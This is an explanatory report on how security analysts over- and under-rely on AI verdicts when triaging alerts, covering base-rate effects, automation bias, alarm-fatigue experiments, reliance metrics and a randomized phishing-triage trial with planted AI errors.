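# Overreliance on AI in Security Alert Monitoring and How Interface Design Affects It

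## How security alerts reach an analyst and what overreliance means

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Most of its work begins with alerts, which are notices from a detection system that an event may be part of an attack. Artificial intelligence (AI) now scores, labels, groups and investigates many of these alerts, while people usually remain responsible for the decisions. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong and the analyst could have done better alone. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring the AI when it is right and the analyst is wrong. Interface design affects both, because analysts see the AI's output on a screen and often have only minutes to judge it.

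### The path of an alert

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) describes a case from a working SOC in which a machine inside a company's network began probing other machines to see which services they offered. Attackers often start an intrusion with this kind of probing, called port scanning. The logs held 2,034 related events over four hours. The SOC's security information and event management system (SIEM), the central platform that collects logs and compares them with detection rules, found matches and raised 15 alerts.

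Alerts like these join a queue for triage, the first decision on each alert. A tier-1 analyst, usually a junior member of the team, either closes the alert as harmless or escalates it for investigation. In this case, the asset database, the company's register of its machines and their roles, listed the source address as the company's own vulnerability scanner. The scanner was running a scheduled check, so the analyst could safely close the alerts. If the address had belonged to an ordinary office laptop, escalation would have been the better choice. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labour in which tier-2 analysts investigate incidents, and tier-3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for threats.

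The two possible mistakes at triage have different consequences. An unnecessary escalation wastes analysts' time, but somebody looks at the case again. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may receive no further review. A wrong closure can therefore let an attack proceed undetected.

### Where AI enters

Hubbard, writing for the security training organisation SANS Institute, divides SOC work into collecting data, detecting threats, triage, investigation and response, and sees AI changing every stage. Five uses matter most to the analyst working the queue. A model can score alerts to rank them by how likely or how serious an attack each appears to be. It can attach a verdict, such as "malicious" or "benign". It can combine alerts that share a machine, user, time or pattern into one alert group, so the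 15 alerts from the vulnerability scanner would appear as a single item. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, can search the logs and write up an investigation with a recommendation. Some systems also close alerts automatically, so no analyst sees them.

AI systems that investigate alerts on their own vary widely in quality. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a staged attack, through a live SIEM and had LLM agents decide on 1,247 alerts. Each agent started from a single alert and had to find its own evidence. Five common designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the 225 alerts that belonged to the attack. When an agent's searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result only means that one particular search found nothing. Self-review made one design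 less accurate, correcting 16 wrong decisions but overturning 79 correct ones.

The researchers then built a system called AIDA, in which separate agents gather evidence, challenge the proposed decision and judge the dispute. It requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. This is a large improvement, but the test was narrow. No human analyst took part, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two noisy forms of web scanning, so the test provides little evidence of how well AIDA detects quieter attacks. Ndichu and colleagues found a similar gap in the wider literature, where only a small number of the 87 core studies they reviewed on AI for alert screening had evidence from production use or the field.

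### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real attacks. Recall is the share of real attacks that a system catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are malicious. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, connects them:

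precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose one event in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Among a million events there are 100 attacks, of which the detector flags 99. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless events, producing 9,999 false alerts. The analysts receive 10,098 alerts and 99 of them are real, so precision is just under 1%.

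Raising recall to 100% would hardly change this, since it would add only one real alert. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 9%. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless event in 10,000. Ndichu and colleagues credit Axelsson with formalising this obstacle for security monitoring as the base-rate fallacy, in which people judge an alert by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are.

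Measurements from practice are, if anything, less favourable than the example. In one large SOC, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack, according to *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* by Yang, Chen and colleagues, as cited by Ndichu and colleagues. Because this figure is a share of alerts rather than events, an AI that sorts alerts after detection also faces a very low base rate. For example, attack alerts made up 18% of AIDA's test set, and about 95% of the alerts it escalated were real. It wrongly escalated only about 1.1% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates but one real attack per 10,000 alerts, fewer than 1% of its escalations would be real.

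Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance under these conditions. A system that labelled every alert in such a queue "benign" would be right 99.99% of the time but would miss every real threat.

### False alarms and benign triggers

Analysts see this imbalance in their daily work, but they do not all mean the same thing by "false positive". Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 18 agreed that detection and first analysis needed a human. The title comes from a lead analyst who put the share of false positives at 99% and said "we still have to look at them".

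This figure combines false alarms with benign triggers, which were distinguished in the interviews. A false alarm is an alert with no real security-related event behind it, and it reflects badly on the tool. A benign trigger is an alert where the rule correctly matched what its author wrote it to match, but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. For example, one interviewee described a rule that correctly detected vulnerable versions of Java but produced a flood of alerts because many companies knowingly run old versions. The distinction is not always clear. Another rule, meant to catch attacks on databases, fired every time a customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command for deleting data.

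Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the reported false positives were benign triggers. This may explain why an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff did not regard false positives as a major problem. It also limits what better detection can achieve, because dismissing a benign trigger requires knowledge of the organisation. An interviewee recalled a customer whose traffic disappeared on Fridays, which looked suspicious until the team considered local working hours. In another case, analysts investigated heavy traffic to an outside company before learning that their customer had just bought it. An AI without such facts can reach a reasonable but wrong verdict, which an analyst who has them is well placed to correct.

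Outside pressure also affects the decision. Some SOCs monitor other companies' networks for a fee, and interviewees said that analysts there pass on doubtful alarms to be safe, partly for fear of looking incompetent or incurring fines. The study is a limited guide to AI because only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools. The researchers also recruited through their own contacts, and five of the seven SOCs were in the United Kingdom.

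### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

When the screen shows an AI verdict, the analyst can follow or reject it. The verdict can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Analyst follows the AI | Analyst rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct decision | Wrong decision: underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Wrong decision: overreliance, if the analyst could have done better alone | Correct decision: the analyst catches the error |

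The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following the AI where it is likely to be right and checking it where it is likely to be wrong. Distrusting everything the AI reports does not keep an organization safe. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that in 2013, a newly installed detection tool at the American retailer Target flagged the malware that thieves were using to steal customers' card data. Analysts in Bangalore escalated the alarm to a second team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had disabled that function.

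Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, such as by disconnecting a harmless server from the network because the AI labeled it compromised. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when an analyst overlooks an intrusion that the AI ranked at the bottom of the list. A wrong "benign" verdict can lead to an error with elements of both, because the analyst who closes the alert acts on wrong advice and misses an attack. For a SOC, it makes sense to count this as an omission.

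Complacency is a related problem of attention in which the operator checks an automated system less often or less carefully than its reliability justifies. A complacent analyst may never open the logs, while an analyst with automation bias may read them, see evidence against the AI's verdict and still accept it. Overreliance can also have simpler causes, such as a lack of time or of access to the evidence.

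Overreliance is hard to spot in a SOC's ordinary records. Since nearly all alerts are harmless, an analyst who accepts every "benign" verdict will be right almost every time, and so will one who checks each verdict. The difference appears only when the AI is wrong and somebody knows the true answer. A fair test must also establish what the analyst would have decided without the AI.

### How accurate analysts are without AI

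Few studies have measured this on real alerts. Moosmann and colleagues did so in April 2025 with 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe. They used six cases from the SOC's records, four false positives and two real threats. Each analyst had 30 minutes and the usual tools, but no AI. The analysts had to say whether each alarm was true or false and explain why in their own words.

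The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right (83%). They did slightly better on the false positives (41 of 48) than on the real threats (19 of 24). All 12 recognised the vulnerability scan, but three wrongly dismissed a machine's attempt to contact a server that attackers use to control infected computers. The 83% should be read with some caution, because the researchers chose the cases by hand and an analyst who called every alarm false would have scored 67%. A third of the cases were real threats, a far higher share than analysts see in a normal queue. The participants also worked without the colleagues they might otherwise have consulted. In an earlier exercise by Kersten and colleagues, which Moosmann and colleagues use for comparison, four practitioners judged ten alerts each and got 36 of 40 right, taking a median of ten minutes per alert.

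Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a correct explanation. In one case, ordinary activity by software developers had triggered the alerts. Eleven analysts classified it correctly, but only one could explain why. Some of the others confirmed that it had just felt normal. Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations. Many participants complained that information was missing, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database. The researchers suspect that people struggled to find and combine it under time pressure, and they see how data is organised and presented as the practical bottleneck in triage.

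Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that the poor explanations may partly reflect a lack of practice at writing them. The finding still matters for work with AI, because someone who reaches the right answer by intuition has few arguments against a fluent AI-written investigation that reaches the wrong one. The study did not test whether this happens, since no group worked with AI assistance.

### How widely SOCs use AI and how far staff trust it

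Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, reports that 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as a defined part of SOC operations and 43% outside any defined workflow. The survey, published in June, had 444 respondents. One edition of the report lists the security company Horizon3.ai as its sponsor, and Dataminr's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) lists Dataminr, another vendor, as a sponsor of the same survey. Crowley considers an analyst who trusts a bad tool a bigger risk than the tool itself, but the survey collected people's own accounts of their work and did not observe it.

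Other figures come from companies that sell security products and have an interest in the answers. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Dropzone AI survey in which 39% of respondents had AI in full production, while 55% of alerts were never investigated. *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026) covers a Prophet Security report that links wider adoption with more neglected alerts. *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (Darktrace, 2026) reports that 77% of organisations have AI in their security toolsets, but that trust is lagging behind. *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026) includes a Swimlane survey in which most staff said that AI made their work more satisfying, including those who felt it was holding back their skills. Views also differed by seniority. In a 2025 survey for Exabeam, 71% of executives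 saw productivity gains from AI, against 22% of analysts (Digitalisation World, *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners*).

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) has the most detailed figures on trust, from a survey of 536 security and IT practitioners. Of these, 49% had confidence in AI to classify threats without human involvement, 37% to triage alerts and 30% to confirm that a threat is real. About two-thirds said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than 20 times. These answers suggest that people do follow wrong advice, but the rate can't be calculated from them, and they exclude errors that nobody noticed. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, and SANS (2026) names 14 sponsors, including Google, Microsoft and Broadcom.

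In an interview for Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), Bromiley advised analysts to learn how a tool tends to fail and to verify its output "in proportion to what being wrong costs you". Many teams lack the measurements to follow that advice. In the AI survey, 45% of respondents tracked the time and money AI saved, but only 25% tracked recall. A SOC that does not track recall may know that its queue has shrunk without knowing how many attacks its AI has missed.

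## How false alarms and rare attacks change an operator's attention

When an AI misses an attack, only a person can still catch it. People's experience with the system affects how closely they check activity the AI has treated as harmless, which partly determines whether they catch the attack. Much of the research on this comes from aviation and process control, where operators have long worked with imperfect alarms. In these studies, a false alarm is any alarm without a real threat, so the term also covers the benign triggers that SOC analysts describe.

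### Compliance and reliance

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system gives a warning, and reliance means staying passive when it gives none. "Overreliance" is broader than Meyer's "reliance", since it can involve wrongly following a warning as well as wrongly trusting silence. An analyst who escalates an alert because the AI labelled it "malicious" is complying, while one who leaves a machine's logs unread because the AI raised no alert about it is relying. A "benign" verdict works much like silence, since it means that no action is needed.

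An operator's compliance should depend on the detector's precision, and reliance should depend on its negative predictive value, which is the share of silent cases that are harmless. False alarms lower precision, and misses lower the negative predictive value. When threats become rarer, precision falls but the negative predictive value rises, so the operator should comply less with the same detector's alarms and rely more on its silence.

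After many false alarms, people may respond more slowly or not at all. Researchers call this loss of compliance the cry-wolf effect. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, cite an experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were real, but slowly when only 25% were. Operators who know that the system misses events go back to checking the raw data between alarms, which takes time from their other work.

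Designers can trade false alarms for misses, or the reverse, by moving the threshold at which an alarm sounds. Wickens and Colcombe tested this in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), with two groups of 12 student pilots. The pilots steered a cursor with a joystick to simulate flying while a traffic display warned them of possible collisions. For every 80 aircraft, the basic alarm gave one group 10 false alarms and 10 misses, and the other group 16 false alarms and 4 misses.

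The pilots with more false alarms and fewer misses steered more accurately, probably because they spent less time watching traffic that the system had not flagged. In some conditions they responded to conflicts about a second later, which is a mild cry-wolf effect. They were also much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, which the researchers could not fully explain. Wickens and Colcombe advise caution about more extreme settings, because about 70% of the alarms these pilots received were still real. In a SOC, the share of real alarms can be below 1%.

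False alarms may also weaken reliance, though this is less clear. Meyer regarded compliance with alarms and reliance on the system's silence as largely independent, and some experiments support this. In others, including one by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, false alarms reduced both. This may be because people form a single opinion of a system, so those tired of its false alarms also trust its silence less. In a SOC, this would mean more dismissed alerts, but perhaps also more searching for attacks the AI missed.

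### Four experiments on unreliable alarms

Manzey and colleagues ran four laboratory experiments with 256 students in total. The students monitored the quality of containers in a simulated chemical plant while doing mental arithmetic to order supplies. An alarm flagged 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers kept these rates fixed and varied only the share of faulty containers, from 5% to 81%, so the alarm's precision ranged from 10% to 90% across five groups. Everyone practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the alarm's true figures.

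In the first experiment, 56 participants had no way to check an alarm. When precision was 70% or 90%, 16 of 21 participants acted on nearly every alarm. When it was 50% or lower, 16 of 35 ignored at least 90% of the alarms, 16 acted on some and ignored others, and three acted on all of them.

Ignoring nearly every alarm earned the most points in the groups with precision below 50%. Participants lost two points for each wrong decision, whether they missed a fault or intervened needlessly. At 10% precision, ignoring every alarm would be correct 90% of the time, while acting on a random 10% of alarms, a habit called probability matching, would be correct only 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). The participants with mixed responses acted even more often than probability matching would predict, on 20% of alarms in the 10% group and 66% in the 50% group. Manzey and colleagues think these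 participants were reluctant to ignore an alarm. Where a miss would be far more serious than a false alarm and nobody can check whether an alarm is real, the researchers recommend binding rules on how to respond, or graded alarms that show how likely a threat is.

Behaviour changed in the second experiment, where 80 participants could open a heat image of the container that always revealed the right answer. Each check interrupted their arithmetic for about eight seconds. In the two groups with the lowest precision, nobody ignored 90% of the alarms, and by the second half of the session only two people ignored more than half of them. Most participants checked almost every alarm, even when nine in ten were false.

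As a result, participants with the least precise alarms made the best decisions. They responded correctly to 98% of alarms at 10% precision, compared with 87% at 90% precision, where many acted without checking. Ignoring an alarm with a 10% chance of being real carries the same risk of error as acting on one with a 90% chance. Participants accepted the second risk much more readily, although the penalties were equal. Checking also reduced the number of supply orders they completed. The three groups with precision of 50% or less averaged about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

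In the third experiment, with 60 participants, each check took longer, about 14 seconds. People checked slightly less often, but the pattern stayed the same. The fourth experiment, with another 60 participants, added a third task, which had a larger effect. At 10% precision, participants now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. At 70%, participants acted on most alarms without checking. Checking remained the most common response at 30% and 50%.

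When misses were more common, people checked more of the unflagged containers, but mainly if they had time. In the second experiment, participants checked almost none of these containers when 98% of them were good, and about 40% when 93% were good. In the busier fourth experiment, the same drop raised checking to only about 9%.

These results probably overstate how much checking would help in a SOC. Checking the heat image settled every case within seconds, while SOC analysts can spend many minutes on an alert and still get it wrong. Even the least accurate alarm in the plant was right far more often than a typical security alert. The experiments do suggest, however, that the cry-wolf effect depends heavily on whether people can check an alarm and have time to do so, and is not an automatic reaction to false alarms.

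### False alarms in a security task

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, recruited 52 people at the University of North Carolina Wilmington through email lists for computing students, two security courses and the university's IT security office. Each person played a junior analyst reviewing simulated "impossible travel" alerts, in which one user logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins, such as Seattle and Moscow 1.75 hours apart.

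The alerts listed failed and successful logins, the type of internet provider and the likelihood that the user had a virtual private network, which can make a login appear to come from elsewhere. A playbook gave travel times and a level of concern for each city. Participants decided whether to escalate each alert. One group saw 25 real and 25 false alarms, and the other saw seven real and 43 false. The researchers call these false alarm rates of 50% and 86%, meaning the share of alarms that are false. Participants did not know the rate and received no feedback during the main task. The researchers excluded one person who failed an attention check.

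| | 50% false alarms (25 people) | 86% false alarms (26 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, mean (median) | 78% (83%) | 69% (86%) |
| Precision, mean (median) | 80% (80%) | 42% (33%) |
| Correct decisions, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in recall was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that false alarms don't harm detection, because each person in the 86% group saw just seven real alarms, so missing one lowered their recall by 14 percentage points.

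The fall in precision was significant, but the mix of alarms explains almost all of it. With recall of 78% and precision of 80%, a person in the first group would catch about 20 of the 25 real alarms and wrongly escalate about five of the 25 false ones. With the same error rates, that person would catch five or six of the second group's seven real alarms and wrongly escalate about eight of its 43 false ones. Precision would be about 39%, close to the second group's actual 42%. Layman and Roden suggest that a 50% false alarm rate would make analysts substantially more accurate. That rate would reduce wasted escalations, but the experiment does not show that people judged individual alarms any better at that rate.

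Participants spent an average of 21 seconds on each alarm in the group with 86% false alarms and 16 seconds in the group with 50%. Layman and Roden suggest that people put more effort into verifying alarms from an unreliable system, or that they saw too few real attacks to learn what one looks like. They cite an earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues that supports the second explanation. People who had trained on a set with 52% attacks later caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than people who had trained on a set with 12%. False alarms may also have taken longer to judge than real ones, which the analysis cannot rule out because it did not time the two separately.

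Participants showed no sign of ignoring alarms en masse. One participant in the 86% group reported escalating doubtful cases "so that a threat would not go unnoticed". This resembles the behaviour in the chemical plant when evidence was available. The participants also had no other task competing for their time, unlike analysts with a growing queue.

### Sensitivity and the response criterion

A person can miss an attack because it looks harmless, or because the person wants strong evidence before reporting anything. Signal detection theory separates these causes. It assumes that every case gives the observer some impression of how suspicious it is. Threats look more suspicious on average, but the two kinds of case overlap, and the observer reports a threat whenever the impression passes a certain cut-off. If H is the hit rate (the same as recall) and F is the false-positive rate, the standard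 formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the observer tells threats from harmless cases, and 0 means the observer is guessing. The response criterion, c, measures how much evidence the observer needs before reporting a threat. It is 0 for a neutral observer, negative for one who reports threats readily and positive for one who is reluctant to report them.

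The alarm in the chemical plant had a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.4. Since z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.4) is −0.25, its d′ was about 1.09 and its c about −0.29. The alarm was only moderately good at telling faulty containers from good ones, and its settings favoured sounding. Suppose a human inspector has the same d′ but a criterion (c) of 0.5. The inspector would wrongly flag only 15% of the good containers, but would catch just 52% of the faulty ones, compared with the alarm's 80%, despite being equally able to tell them apart.

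Rare threats give people a reason to shift their criterion in this direction. If p is the base rate and correct decisions carry no cost, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is:

c = ln[((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

With a base rate of 5%, a d′ of 1.09, and misses and false alarms weighted equally, the best criterion is about 2.7. An inspector who followed it would make the fewest mistakes overall but catch less than 2% of the threats. If a miss counted 19 times as much as a false alarm, the best criterion would be 0 and the inspector would catch 71%. An analyst whose managers count only wrong escalations therefore has an incentive to miss attacks.

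### The prevalence effect

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Sawyer and Hancock demonstrated this in *Hacking The Human* (2018) with simulated clerical work involving sensitive personal information. Participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy followed a logarithmic curve, so each halving of the attack rate lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points.

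The rarest condition contained only about three attacks per person, so one mistake changed an individual's result by a third. Handling office email also differs from triage, where a detector has already marked every item as suspicious. In a doctoral dissertation, Sawyer (2015) found that more frequent targets also improved accuracy in simulated driving and battlefield decisions, which makes it less likely that the effect is limited to email.

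*Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016), an experiment closer to network monitoring, found that the pace of work matters too. For 40 minutes, 24 volunteers watched a scrolling list of network addresses and pressed a key when the newest entry matched an earlier one. The list updated either eight or 16 times a minute. Participants caught 72% of the matches when these appeared in 5% of updates and 83% when they appeared in 20%.

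Nearly all of that difference came from the faster list, where participants caught 56% of rare matches and 77% of common ones. With the slower list, they caught about 89% of both rare and common matches. Detection also fell over time, from about 80% in each of the first three ten-minute periods to 69% in the last. With only six people in each condition, the combined effect of pace and rarity narrowly missed statistical significance. Software could also have found these matches, although Sawyer and colleagues meant the task to represent new attacks that no automatic rule covers yet.

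Layman and Roden note that their recall result seems to conflict with the email experiment. They suggest that people miss a larger share of attacks only when real ones are very rare. Real alarms made up 14% of the items in their harder condition, compared with 1% in the email condition and even less in most SOC queues.

Analysts can miss rare attacks for different reasons, which may need different design fixes. Those who rarely see an attack come to expect a harmless explanation, so they may require stronger evidence before reporting one, even if they can still distinguish attacks from harmless activity as well as before. Fatigue or wandering attention can also cause misses by reducing their sensitivity, or ability to make that distinction. Changing the incentives might correct the first problem but would do little for an analyst who is no longer looking at the screen.

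### Complacency as a division of attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and explained both in terms of attention. They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated task for the operator's attention. Operators then focus on the manual tasks, which will not get done without them, and monitor the automation less. They found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

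Automation bias involves a later lapse in attention, after the operator has received advice. The operator may check only some of the evidence that could contradict the advice, or look at all of it without taking it in. For example, after reading a "benign" verdict on a suspicious login, an analyst might open the log but overlook the unfamiliar country because the question already seems settled. On this account, complacency and automation bias overlap, and telling people to be more careful will not prevent either if their workload still pulls their attention elsewhere.

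The fourth chemical plant experiment fits this explanation, since participants checked less when they had another task to do. A SOC queue creates similar competition, because confirming a "benign" verdict takes time away from alerts that nobody has examined. Skipping the check also seems safe. Attacks are rare, so an analyst can skip hundreds of checks without any bad result, which makes the next check seem even less worthwhile.

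### When a better detector weakens the human check

A more accurate detector can leave people worse at catching the attacks it still misses. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) describes an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which participants flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the instruments for failures. The system was 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable. When it was more reliable, participants caught fewer of the failures it missed and took longer to notice them. They did not improve over three sessions of about 100 minutes each.

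However, several studies that Onnasch and colleagues review found that people adjusted their monitoring well to a system's reliability. More importantly, a person and a system together usually catch more when the system is more reliable. In Wickens and Dixon's analysis of 22 studies, joint performance rose steadily with reliability. Below about 70% reliability, it was worse than the performance of people working without automation.

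Both findings can be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose a detector catches 80% of attacks and an analyst finds half of the rest, so together they catch 90%. If a better detector catches 95% and the analyst, now less watchful, finds only a fifth of the rest, the joint rate rises to 96%. But if the new detector caught only 85% and the analyst stopped looking altogether, the joint rate would fall to 85%.

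Onnasch and colleagues had 65 students monitor engine gauges while doing two other tasks. One group had no alarm, and the other four had alarms that caught between 69% and 94% of the critical events. All four groups with alarms monitored the gauges better than the group without one, and the group with the best alarm did best. Eye-tracking showed that the group with the worst alarm had to give the monitoring more attention to get this benefit, and its performance on one of the other tasks suffered.

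Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which automation that stops more attacks makes people more likely to miss the remaining ones. This applies directly to a filter that blocks malicious emails before staff see them. AI triage affects the analysts' queue differently, because it mostly removes harmless alerts. With AIDA's error rates and one real attack per 10,000 alerts, most escalations would still be false, but real attacks would make up a far larger share of the alerts analysts see than before.

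The low prevalence would instead affect anyone reviewing the alerts the AI had closed. Only about one in 320,000 of those would be a real attack, so a reviewer could work for years without finding one, unless the SOC seeded test alerts among them.

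## What analysts do when the AI's verdict is wrong

To measure overreliance, researchers give people cases with known answers, make sure the AI gets some of them wrong, and find out what people would have decided without its verdict.

### How researchers measure reliance

One method is to ask each person twice. In the procedure that Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, recommend, a person judges a case alone, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. The researchers set aside cases where the AI agrees with the person's first answer, since nobody can tell whose judgement the person relied on. They calculate two rates from the disagreements:

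relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person was wrong at first and correctly switched to the AI's answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person was right at first and correctly rejected the AI's answer ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

A low RAIR indicates underreliance, and a low RSR indicates overreliance. Suppose an analyst judges test alerts as malicious or benign and at first disagrees with the AI on 50 of them. The AI is right on 30 of these and the analyst on 20. After seeing the AI's verdicts, the analyst switches on 18 of the 30, so RAIR is 60%, and keeps the original judgment on 15 of the 20, so RSR is 75%. The analyst is now right on 33 of the 50 disputed alerts, compared with 20 when working alone.

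The AI alone would have been right about 30, so in this case the analyst improves on it. That happens only if the analyst corrects more of the AI's errors than the number of its correct verdicts the analyst rejects:

RSR × cases where only the person was right at first > (1 − RAIR) × cases where only the AI was right

Here the analyst corrects 15 errors and rejects 12 correct verdicts.

Simpler measures can hide these differences. The analyst's final answers match the AI's on 473 of the 500 alerts, an agreement rate of 95%. Another analyst could reach the same rate with an RSR of zero by accepting all 20 of the AI's wrong verdicts in the disputed cases and only three of its 30 right ones. Both analysts would have switched 23 times, so counting how often people change their minds would not reveal the problem either.

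Trust questionnaires are also a weak substitute for observing behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people recruited online judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, using 16 reviews chosen so that the AI was wrong about half. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Average trust was almost the same with the highlighting (4.40 on a seven-point scale) as without it (4.45), although people who trusted the AI more tended to have a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice.

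Even a score designed to measure good reliance can mislead if it combines cases where the AI is right with cases where it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised such a score by two to four percentage points, but participants corrected wrong advice in 38% of cases with explanations and 40% without.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Thirteen reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, often crowd workers doing tasks unrelated to their expertise, so the results may not carry over to security analysts.

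In twenty of the experiments, participants also had to make a first decision before seeing the AI's advice. This step changes the task, as Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge. Somebody who has already studied a case and committed to an answer may resist the AI more than an analyst who sees its verdict straight away. The alternative is to compare two randomly chosen groups, one of which never sees the verdict. This can't show which individuals the AI misled, but it keeps the task closer to an analyst's normal work.

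### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, used this second design with professional analysts. Phishing emails imitate trusted senders to steal passwords or install malware. Large companies ask staff to report suspicious messages, and analysts then sort the real attacks from the harmless majority. Bono, who works for Microsoft, tested an AI agent that the company sells for this job. He randomly assigned 167 security analysts from outside the company to three groups:

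- The control group (52 people) saw emails in random order and no sign of AI.
- The verdict group (56 people) saw the emails that the AI had labelled malicious first, along with its verdict on each email and a short explanation.
- The order-only group (59 people) saw emails in the same order as the verdict group, but with no verdicts and no mention of AI.

Each analyst judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. For each one, they could examine screenshots, the email's text, code and links, and cleaned copies of its attachments. They had to choose "malicious" or "non-malicious" and could not go back. They earned four points for correctly identifying an attack and one point for correctly identifying a harmless email. Pay ranged from $35 for an honest effort to $85 for the top tenth, ranked on speed and accuracy together.

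The AI had made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so Bono introduced some. He reversed its verdict on certain emails and replaced each explanation with one from a similar email. For example, an attack that imitated Microsoft 365 received the explanation written for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Bono checked that the new explanations didn't obviously contradict the emails.

In every queue, the AI correctly labelled four attacks and 19 harmless emails, but it labelled one attack "not malicious" and one harmless email "malicious". Its precision and recall were therefore both 80%, close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. Bono told the verdict group that the AI's "malicious" verdicts were about 80% correct and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95% correct.

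| AI's verdict | True answer | Analysts' error rate with the verdict | Analysts' error rate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Attack | 12% | 18% |
| Not malicious | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious (planted error) | Harmless | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious (planted error) | Attack | 46% | 17% |

The verdict group missed 46% of the attacks that the AI had wrongly labelled "not malicious", while the control group missed 17% when judging the same kinds of email without a label. When the "not malicious" label was correct, it helped the verdict group, which wrongly flagged far fewer harmless emails than the control group did. Both differences were statistically significant, but the differences on emails labelled "malicious" were not.

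Some of the 46% of analysts who missed the attack would have missed it anyway, so not all of that figure is overreliance. About 83% of analysts could recognise these attacks without AI, but only 54% did so after seeing the false verdict. Assuming the false verdict didn't help anyone spot an attack, it misled about 35% of those who would otherwise have been right. That is an RSR of about 65%, not far from the roughly 70% that Schemmer and colleagues measured with hotel reviews.

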